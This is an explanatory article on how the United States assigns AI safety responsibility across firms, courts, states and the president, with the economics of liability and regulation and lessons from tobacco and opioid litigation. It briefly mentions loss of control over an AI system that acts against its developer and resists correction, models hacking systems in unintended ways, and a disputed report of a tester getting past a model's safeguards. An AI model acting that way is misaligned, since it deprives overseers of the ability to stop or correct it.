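# How the United States leaves AI safety to firms, courts and states

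## How responsibility for AI safety is divided in the United States

AI safety policy in the United States concerns who must prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems and who must pay for it afterwards. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to hold a licence before it trains or releases an advanced AI model, or to test the model's safety before release. The lack of such requirements matters most for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies choose which dangers to test for and decide when a model is ready for the public. The largest of them also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them.

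Courts and governments can also step in, mostly in particular circumstances. Courts hear claims from people injured by a product. States pass their own AI laws because Congress has not acted, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said at a conference panel in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). President Trump has signed several executive orders on AI and, on September 29, 2026, a White House Accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review noted that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance.

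Democrats will soon take control of Congress, having won both chambers in November 2026 by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies, but it is still unclear what any legislation would look like.

The table shows what each of these actors can do about a privately built model.

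| | Inspect a model | Delay a release | Demand information | Impose a fine | Award damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Yes, their own | Yes, their own | Only by contract | No | No, but they can pay to settle |
| Courts | Through the parties' experts, once someone sues | By injunction | Yes, from parties and witnesses | Where a statute sets a penalty, or someone defies a court order | Yes |
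| State governments | Where a state statute allows it | By statute, or by asking a court | Yes, through investigations and reporting laws | Where a statute sets one, often through a court | No, but they can sue for money and create rights to sue |
| President and federal agencies | By agreement with the developer | Only under a statute, such as export control law | Where a statute allows it | Where a statute allows it | No |
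| Congress | Could authorise an agency to; has not | Could require a licence; has not | Yes, by subpoena | Could set fines by statute | Could create, widen or limit rights to sue |

A developer can examine its own model and hold it back whenever it likes, but every public body needs a statute, a lawsuit or the developer's consent to do either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, relies on developers' consent.

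### What a president can order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials of the executive branch. It has legal force only if it rests on one of the president's own powers, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* applies to every form of presidential directive. The Congressional Research Service also quotes a House committee's 1957 statement that the president has no authority over individual citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Hugo Black wrote, in a passage that the National Constitution Center quotes, that the power to issue such an order had to come from Congress or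 the Constitution.

Congress has passed no general law on the release of AI models, so a president who wants to regulate one has little law to rely on. In his order of June 2, 2026, Trump could instruct the National Security Agency to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities because the agency works for him, but developers choose whether to take part in the resulting review. Just Security called the lack of a mandatory review the order's main flaw, but Trump would have needed a statute that applied to developers to require one. President Biden had relied on such a statute for part of his 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require reports from companies training the largest models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

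Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order places no obligations on private parties and has no enforcement provision.

Existing statutes can still give a president considerable power. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

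Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let the department send a single company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public comment period a new regulation would normally need. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

It is doubtful that the law stretches this far. Rozenshtein thought the authority at least plausible on its face, but he also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export law, because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text of the rules, which treat the "release" of technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export. But Commerce had explained in 2016 that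 potential access alone is not a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival might train its own system on the model's answers to a vast number of questions, a technique known as distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as this kind of export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from the program.

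None of this helped Anthropic at the time. The letter worked within hours, before any court could rule on it. A company filed suit over the directive on June 23. A week later Commerce relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Rozenshtein objected that the letter had no standard behind it, and the facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

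A president also controls what the government buys. In February 2026, after months of negotiations over military use, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Lau and Frame, 2026, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such an order deprives a developer of a customer but does not require the developer to make its models safer.

### State law and federal law

States have a general power to legislate for the health and safety of their residents, and they can use it to regulate AI companies without federal permission. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such a law applies unless federal law displaces it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption where a state rule conflicts with a federal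 one, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state law.

A president's wish for a single national standard does not override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override them over the previous year: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of them a statute. Executive Order 14365 puts indirect pressure on states. Under it, the attorney general formed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws lose eligibility for part of a federal broadband grant. Despite both measures, a state law stays in force unless a judge strikes it down or the state's legislature changes or repeals it. Colorado's legislature rewrote its AI law in May 2026, before any court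 had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Unlike the president, Congress has the power to override state AI laws, but it has so far declined to use it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts that vote among the industry's setbacks. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author now wants floor preemption, in which a federal minimum displaces weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in place. Even the original bill would preserve generally applicable law, which normally includes the rules that let injured people sue.

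### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes it.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 29, 2025: California enacts its law on frontier developers.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models.
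- September 29, 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.

### What a lawsuit can do

One example can explain the legal terms. Suppose a company sells a household assistant built on a frontier model. A user asks how to clean a mouldy shower, the assistant recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the fumes put her in hospital. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000.

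She could sue for *negligence*, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. She must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury and that she suffered a loss. If testers had seen the model recommend toxic mixtures and nobody fixed it, her case is strong. If the company tested sensibly and the answer was a fluke, she may well lose and bear the $60,000 herself. What counts as reasonable changes with industry practice, and Arnold & Porter expects that voluntary commitments like the accord can come to shape the standard, even for companies that never signed.

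Under *strict liability*, a company can be liable for an injury even if it was careful. The injured person still has to show that the company's activity or product caused the injury. American courts traditionally reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for some defective products.

*Product liability*, the body of law on injuries from defective products, combines strict liability and negligence. A product can have a manufacturing defect (one bottle in a batch is contaminated), a defective design, or inadequate warnings. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, while many courts judge designs and warnings by tests close to negligence. The user in the example would probably argue that a filter for toxic mixtures was a cheap and obvious part of any safe design. The company might answer that its assistant is a service, or speech, and so not a "product".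 Courts have not settled that point.

If the assistant gave the same advice to thousands of people and they filled a county's emergency rooms, the county or the state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) could sue for *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or welfare. The claim concerns harm to the community, and the government can ask for the cost of remedying that harm as well as an end to the conduct.

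If internal emails showed that managers knew of the danger and shipped the assistant anyway, a jury could add *punitive damages*, which is money beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's own damages, so a victim who lost $60,000 would rarely receive much more than $540,000 in punitive damages.

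A court can also issue an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it. For example, the court might order the company to block advice on cleaning chemicals until it repairs the model. Unlike most of these remedies, an injunction can come before anyone is hurt, but the person asking for it generally has to show a real and fairly immediate threat of injury.

Many suits end before a verdict in a *settlement*, a contract in which the company pays or changes its conduct and the other side drops the claim. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, and a private settlement may keep the evidence out of public view. A settlement with a state can also commit the company to years of outside monitoring. Other cases reach a verdict, as two major ones against social media companies did in March 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

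### Ordinary harm and tail risk

The poisoned user has suffered an ordinary harm, in the sense that she can identify who was injured and roughly how, the company can afford to pay, and similar accidents will happen often enough for companies and insurers to learn what they cost. Severe harms, including death, can be ordinary in this sense.

A tail risk is a low-probability event that would cause extremely large losses. Two kinds dominate the debate about frontier AI. In one, a person uses a model's help to carry out a mass-casualty attack, for instance with a pathogen or a chemical weapon. In the other, people lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. Concern about both extends beyond critics of the industry. The White House Accord lists biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems in unintended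 ways among the things companies should monitor.

A developer that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it. Suppose an attack killed 100,000 people, and value each death at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below what federal agencies use when they weigh safety rules. The loss would be $1 trillion. If the developer owned $100 billion, a court could take all of it and the victims would still bear $900 billion of the loss. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, because private insurers avoid risks whose losses are too large, too correlated or too poorly understood, and a first-of-its-kind AI catastrophe could pose all three problems.

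The lawsuit itself would also be harder to win. After an attack, the developer would argue that the criminal who carried it out caused the deaths. An injunction before an attack would be difficult to get, because hardly anyone could persuade a judge that they in particular faced an immediate threat. The boundary between the two categories is also unclear, since an AI-assisted cyberattack that closed hospitals in several states might bankrupt a small developer but not a large one.

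Ex ante regulation sets rules that apply before harm occurs, such as duties to test, audit or obtain a licence. Ex post liability is the duty to pay for harm after it occurs, enforced through lawsuits. The United States relies mainly on ex post liability and, to a lesser extent, on company promises and state reporting laws that apply earlier. It is unclear whether mechanisms that mostly act after harm, and that differ from state to state, can handle losses that nobody could pay for. That depends first on how much the threat of a lawsuit changes what a company does beforehand.

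## The economic theory of lawsuits and safety rules

Economists treat the threat of a lawsuit as a kind of price. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it, even if no official inspects its work. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when this threat works better or worse than safety rules set in advance.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules on four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it might never be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

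### The four factors and frontier AI

Developers' knowledge is a reason to prefer lawsuits to safety rules, at least for ordinary harm. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its testers found and what another safeguard would cost, while an agency would have to get most of this information from the developer. The developer's advantage is smaller for tail risks. No developer has a record of past AI catastrophes to learn from, and a government may know things the developer does not, such as which groups are trying to make a pathogen. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a similar case, in which only the regulator knows one part of the danger. Companies that underestimate that part take too little care even if they could pay for all the harm they cause, and a rule can correct this.

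Developers' ability to pay damages is a reason to use lawsuits for small harms and safety rules for very large ones, since few if any could pay for an attack that killed 100,000 people.

The chance that a firm will escape a lawsuit is mostly a reason to prefer safety rules to liability. Shavell pointed out that victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or that the harm may be spread so widely that nobody sues. If a terrorist consulted three chatbots and several textbooks, victims would struggle to show which of them made the attack possible, particularly if one of the models ran on the terrorist's own computer and left no record with its developer. Tracing is easier when a company runs the model on its own servers and keeps logs.

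Administrative cost slightly favours lawsuits. Courts spend money only after something goes wrong, whereas an agency has to pay its inspectors every year, so lawsuits save the most when accidents are rare. But inspecting the few frontier developers would cost little, and litigation after a mass-casualty attack could last for decades. Either cost would be tiny compared with a $1 trillion loss.

Shavell thought existing law broadly followed these factors, leaving the typical accident to lawsuits and directly regulating many serious hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, harm from a chatbot's bad cleaning advice can be left to lawsuits, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen should also be subject to safety rules.

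### How much precaution a firm buys

Suppose a company spends *x* dollars on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. If an accident would cause harm *h*, the expected cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

This total is lowest where −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1, meaning the last dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm. A company that always paid in full for its accidents would face the same total and choose the same *x*. No official would need to know *p*(*x*), which is the main attraction of liability.

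Now suppose that the company owns assets *y*, and that after an accident the victims sue successfully with probability *q*. The company chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min{*h*, *y*},

where min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*, each dollar of precaution saves the company less than it saves society, so the company stops spending too early. As an illustration, assume that doubling the spending always halves the probability. The company's spending then rises with the square root of the amount it stands to lose. If it can lose only a tenth of the harm, it spends about 32% of the right amount, and an accident is about three times as likely as it should be.

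Once a possible harm exceeds a company's assets, liability gives the company no added incentive to prevent a larger one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a possible $100,000 liability the same as one of $30,000. A developer with $100 billion likewise has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than an equally likely one costing $100 billion.

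Suppose a developer with those assets has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a $200 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, so it is worth taking. But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $50 million, and the developer would not take it. If victims had only an even chance of winning their lawsuit, the developer would save just $25 million. If their chance were below 40%, even a company that could pay the whole $1 trillion would decline the precaution.

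These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $200 million precaution as reasonable care, buying it would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $100 million instead of halving it. The table shows what the developer saves under each rule and how large its assets would have to be for it to buy the precaution.

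| Legal rule | Chance of a successful suit | Expected saving with $100 billion in assets | Assets needed before it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | $50 million | $400 billion |
| Strict liability | 50% | $25 million | $800 billion |
| Negligence | 100% | $100 million | $200 billion |
| Negligence | 50% | $50 million | $400 billion |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates inability to pay from escape from suit, which economists had long treated as one problem. The two need different remedies. If half of all injurers escape suit, courts can restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages for the rest, which is one argument for punitive damages. Doubling has no effect on a company that already cannot pay the original sum.

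Limited assets also make a company too willing to release a dangerous model. Shavell described an electric utility that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility had only $100 million to lose. If the developer in the example skips the precaution, its expected cost of releasing the model is $100 million, while the public's expected loss is $1 billion. A negligence rule does not solve this, because a developer that buys the precaution owes nothing for the remaining 1 in 2,000 risk, which still costs the public $500 million on average.

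Real companies may be more careful than this. Their owners could lose the company's whole market value, which can be far larger than the assets a court could seize. By the table's arithmetic, an owner with more than $400 billion at stake would buy the precaution even under strict liability. Developers also have commercial reasons to protect their users, who may leave if a product hurts them. But most of the people killed in a pathogen attack would never have bought anything from the developer.

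Shavell considered several remedies and found drawbacks in most of them. The law could require a company to have a minimum amount of assets before it does anything dangerous, but a $1 trillion minimum would exclude almost everyone, including companies that could easily pay the expected loss of $1 billion. It could make a parent company liable too, which helps if the parent has money and can control the risk. The threat of prison can deter managers who would not worry about their company going bankrupt, though criminal punishment is expensive. The law could also require the company to buy insurance.

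### What private insurers can cover

Compulsory insurance replaces a loss too large for the developer to pay with a premium it can afford. If the premium were actuarially fair, meaning equal to the expected payout, full cover would cost the developer $1 billion, or $500 million if it took the precaution. It would then spend $200 million on the precaution to save $500 million on the premium.

The developer probably wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. The other $900 million would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average returns never buys such insurance, and a more cautious one buys it only if its assets are large enough.

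Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they cannot. If the premium stays the same whatever a developer does, full insurance removes the developer's financial reason to take care, and the public may be worse off than with no insurance. Insurers can check a physical safety device more easily than they can judge how well a utility trains its staff. With AI, they could probably confirm that a developer had installed a filter against toxic advice, but they would find it harder to tell whether its testers had looked hard enough for ways around the filter.

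An insurer also has to be willing to sell the policy. Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) lists nine criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Losses should happen at random and often enough to measure, their average size should be moderate, and the insurer should be able to survive the largest possible loss. The premium must cover the insurer's costs and still be acceptable to customers, and the payout limit must suit both sides. The insurer also needs some protection against customers who become careless once insured. Finally, the policy must be legal and consistent with public policy.

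Car insurance meets these conditions well. If a million drivers each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 accident, and their accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. The actual total will nearly always fall between $97 million and $103 million. Claims over a chatbot's bad cleaning advice could become similarly predictable as they accumulate, although a single fault in a widely used model might injure thousands of people at once.

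A $1 trillion AI catastrophe fails most of the criteria for an insurable risk. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past claims. An insurer collecting $1 billion a year in premiums would need 1,000 years to fund one payout. The insurer could not spread the risk across many independent customers, because there are few frontier developers and the same method of attack might work on several of their models. Capping the payout at, say, $1 billion would leave the public with nearly all of the loss. Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress had to arrange its insurance by statute.

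### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Calculating the $1 billion premium requires knowing that the probability is 1 in 1,000 and that the loss cannot exceed $1 trillion. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss and so on. Each step adds another $1 billion to the expected loss, so the expected loss has no limit. A distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly as the losses grow has a fat tail.

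Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proved a theorem about such distributions in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He made the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people as they get poorer. In one standard version, halving everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much, and cutting consumption to a tenth makes it worth 100 times as much. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread people know exactly, the average value of an extra future dollar is finite.

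But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of past observations. This uncertainty turns the bell curve into Student's *t* distribution, which gives extreme outcomes much more weight. As consumption falls towards zero, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of such low consumption shrinks. The average value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more certain unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not take the infinity literally, but he concluded that cost-benefit estimates for catastrophes may depend mostly on assumptions about events nobody has observed.

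William Nordhaus objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result needs special assumptions about both the tail and people's preferences. In particular, the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if this were true, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits, for instance by driving to a shop. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that any ceiling on that value removes the infinity. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

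An infinite answer also cannot help anyone choose between dangers. Weitzman's own list of possible catastrophes included asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems, and society cannot spend unlimited amounts on all of them.

These objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that society should pay any price. But even if the expected loss is finite, liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a developer can lose no more than its assets. Each step in the series of ever larger disasters adds $1 billion to society's expected loss. A developer with $100 billion pays the same $100 billion whether the damage is $1 trillion or $100 trillion, so the larger disasters add very little to the amount it expects to pay. The same is true of an insurer whose payouts are capped.

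In the most extreme case, the catastrophe leaves no courts and no one to bring a lawsuit, so the developer's expected liability for that event is zero, however rich the developer is. Liability alone would then give it more reason to prevent a $50 billion accident than to prevent human extinction. Its managers would die too, which gives them a powerful reason for caution apart from the law. But their interest in their own survival does not grow with the number of other people at risk. They may also think the danger is negligible, or believe that a rival will take the same risk anyway.

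### Using lawsuits and rules together

Most of the economic literature favours combining safety rules with lawsuits. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. The safest companies then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. If companies also face lawsuits, the dangerous ones have a reason to exceed the standard. The regulator can then lower the standard and save the safer companies some money, as long as it still requires more precautions than lawsuits alone would produce from the companies that would take the fewest.

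Combining lawsuits with regulation stops helping if companies have too few assets or too little chance of being sued. No company then does more than the rule requires, so regulation alone works just as well. Lawsuits can push a frontier developer with $100 billion to go beyond the legal minimum in preventing harms it could pay for, but preventing a $1 trillion catastrophe must depend mostly on the rule.

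Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from uncertainty. A company deciding how much to spend on safety today does not know what a jury will consider reasonable years later. If it expects juries to be fairly predictable, it may spend somewhat too much, to protect itself from a mistaken verdict. If verdicts look close to random, extra care does little to protect it in court, and it may spend too little. The paper showed that relying on negligence alone is inefficient under such uncertainty and that a safety standard can correct the problem, though the standard should be lower than it would be without lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the argument needed one more assumption, which they considered mild.

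Courts' demands are especially hard to predict for frontier AI, because few cases have reached a verdict and the technology may change before a case reaches a jury. A minimum safety standard set by law would at least prohibit the most careless conduct.

Another reason to combine liability with safety rules is that no payment can fully compensate someone who has died. According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial, and a safety rule can let courts demand more care. The best policy then sets the rule below the level of care courts demand. This fits a common pattern in American law, in which breaking a safety rule can establish negligence but following it does not automatically protect a company from a lawsuit.

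### What a regulator would need to know

The same theory gives reasons to be wary of regulators. For example, the $200 million precaution is worth buying only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 5,000. A regulator that believed the reduction was 1 in 2,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000 would force the developer to spend $200 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

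A court deciding whether a developer was negligent needs much the same information, because it has to judge whether the missing precaution was worth its cost. Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm after it happens. That is a serious advantage in ordinary accidents, where the harm is visible and the company can pay.

Shavell noted that even under the right rules, a company may do too much of a dangerous activity, because it does not pay for the expected harm that remains after it complies. An AI developer could pass every required test on each of 20 models without having to consider the remaining risk of releasing the twentieth.

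A harsher system can deter too much, including useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, assumed that society gains more from a company's activity than the company earns, leaving accidents aside. If courts sometimes punish safe companies by mistake, those companies may give up work that would have benefited the public. Regulators also make mistakes in this model, but replacing lawsuits with a rule can still be efficient. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on how large an AI model's benefits to the public are compared with the harm that courts would fail to deter.

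Shavell's model also assumes that the regulator tries to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. An agency that instead protected established companies or followed a president's political preferences could do much worse than the model predicts, even if it understood the technology perfectly.

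## What tobacco and opioid litigation changed

American lawyers have twice used lawsuits on an enormous scale to try to do what regulators had not done. Congress gave no agency general authority over cigarettes until 2009, and the federal agencies with authority over opioid painkillers used it badly. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) compares the two campaigns. The first began with a single smoker's suit in 1954, and settlements were still being reached in late 2026.

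### Forty years without a win

In March 1954 Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis. Smokers and their families filed hundreds more suits over the next four decades, and none succeeded.

The tobacco companies fought every case through every possible appeal. A 1977 industry memo told lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". Defence lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbours and childhood friends under oath. They also obtained court orders that stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they had found, so each new plaintiff had to start again. The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer, won $400,000 at trial and then lost the award on appeal. They dropped the case in 1992, after nearly a decade. By then their lawyers had spent more than $500,000 on expenses alone.

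Jurors also tended to blame smokers for smoking. Congress had made it easier for the companies to argue this by requiring health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966. In the Cipollone case, the Supreme Court held that a later labelling law preempted most claims that the companies had failed to warn people, so a weak federal rule took away one of smokers' main legal arguments.

In Shavell's basic model, a company can reduce its expected liability only by taking precautions. Tobacco companies also reduced theirs by spending heavily on lawyers, which kept the chance of a successful suit close to zero. While this worked, the threat of damages gave them little reason to change how they made or sold cigarettes.

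### The state suits and the 1998 settlement

In the early 1990s, whistleblowers released internal documents showing that tobacco companies had manipulated nicotine levels, suppressed health research and aimed advertising at children. Then, in May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies to recover what the state had spent treating poor smokers. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen the risk. Moore also hired experienced private lawyers, who worked for a share of any winnings and had enough money to keep the case going. Most other states had filed similar suits by the summer of 1997.

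The legal theory was untested, but judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the suits. The states could then use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Company files showed that the industry had paid for misleading research and cultivated teenagers as "replacement" smokers.

In 1997 the tobacco companies and the states suing them agreed on a $368.5 billion deal that would have let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate nicotine and set targets for reducing underage smoking. In return, the companies would have received broad immunity from class actions. Congress never passed the law the deal required. The companies instead settled with the four states closest to trial for about $40 billion, and in November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 for $206 billion over 25 years.

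Under the agreement, the companies gave up billboards and advertising aimed at children, accepted limits on sponsorship and closed the Tobacco Institute, their trade association. They also put their internal documents online and paid $1.5 billion for a foundation to campaign against smoking.

The tobacco companies' settlement payments depended on future sales, and smokers bore much of the cost. Between 1998 and 2000 the companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack. Studies consistently find that a 10% price increase reduces smoking by 3% to 5%, with larger effects among young and poor people. Research that Engstrom and Rabin cite attributes most of the settlement's effect on smoking to the higher prices.

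The settlement money did much less for public health, because the agreement did not tell states how to spend it. From 2000 to 2019, states spent 2.6% of their combined revenue from tobacco settlements and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers. States had a partial defence, since the suits sought to recover medical costs they had already paid with money they could have spent on roads or schools.

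The settlement also left the FDA without authority over cigarettes. The agency had tried to regulate them in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress passed a law granting that power in 2009. The law let the FDA set standards for tobacco products and required companies to get permission before selling new ones, neither of which the states had obtained in their settlement.

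### Opioid suits before and after 2014

Purdue Pharma, the Sackler family's drug company, began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The FDA had let Purdue claim, without evidence from clinical trials, that the pill's slow release was believed to make it less attractive to drug abusers. Users soon found they could crush the pill to get the whole dose at once.

Patients and bereaved families filed more than 1,400 suits against Purdue between 2001 and 2007. Purdue copied the tobacco companies' defence. It spent about $400 million on litigation in five years, blamed users for their addiction and argued that its duty was to warn doctors, who decided what to prescribe. In December 2003 it issued a press release about the cases it had won, headlined "65-0". In 2007, however, it paid $75 million to about 5,000 people under a confidentiality clause that kept the payment out of the news.

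Prosecutors had more success. In May 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin fraudulently and agreed to pay more than $600 million. The lead prosecutor said this was 90% of its profit on the drug during the offence, which would have left Purdue with the other 10%. Annual sales of OxyContin rose from $1.5 billion in 2002 to almost $3 billion in 2009, despite the guilty plea and a court-ordered promise to stop misrepresenting the risk of addiction.

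In 2014 local governments and then states began a second round of suits, which also targeted other manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. In 2017 a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland for *multidistrict litigation*, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for many separate suits. He eventually had about 2,700. Polster wanted a general settlement, but the plaintiffs were only about a tenth of the governments and other bodies that could have sued. A company that settled with every plaintiff could still have faced thousands of new suits from the others.

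Many of the suits relied on public nuisance law, with mixed results. In 2019, a trial judge ruled that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing was a nuisance and awarded Oklahoma $465 million, but the state's supreme court overturned the judgment 5–1 in November 2021. That same month, a jury in Cleveland found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had contributed to a nuisance in two Ohio counties, and Polster later ordered them to pay about $650 million. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a state product liability statute barred claims of this kind. In *Using Public Nuisance Law to “Solve” the Opioid Crisis*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Malcolm (2021) had argued that such suits targeted companies that had followed the law and that elected officials should deal with the problem.

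Nuisance claims still produced a great deal of money because many companies settled while the law was uncertain. Purdue and another manufacturer, Teva, had agreed to pay Oklahoma $355 million before the trial began. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors completed a national settlement worth up to $26 billion, which also required the distributors to set up a shared system for detecting suspicious orders. WTOP News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026) puts the value of all opioid settlements since 2019 at $57.8 billion. By comparison, the White House estimated in 2017 that the crisis cost more than $500 billion a year.

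The suits continue. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay another $315 million to settle a federal case over opioid prescriptions, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

### The Purdue bankruptcy

By the time Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, the Sacklers had taken $10.7 billion out of the company over about a decade, although nearly half of it went to taxes they paid on the company's behalf. Purdue's owners reduced its assets while its potential liabilities were growing, whereas the economic theory of liability usually treats a company's assets as fixed.

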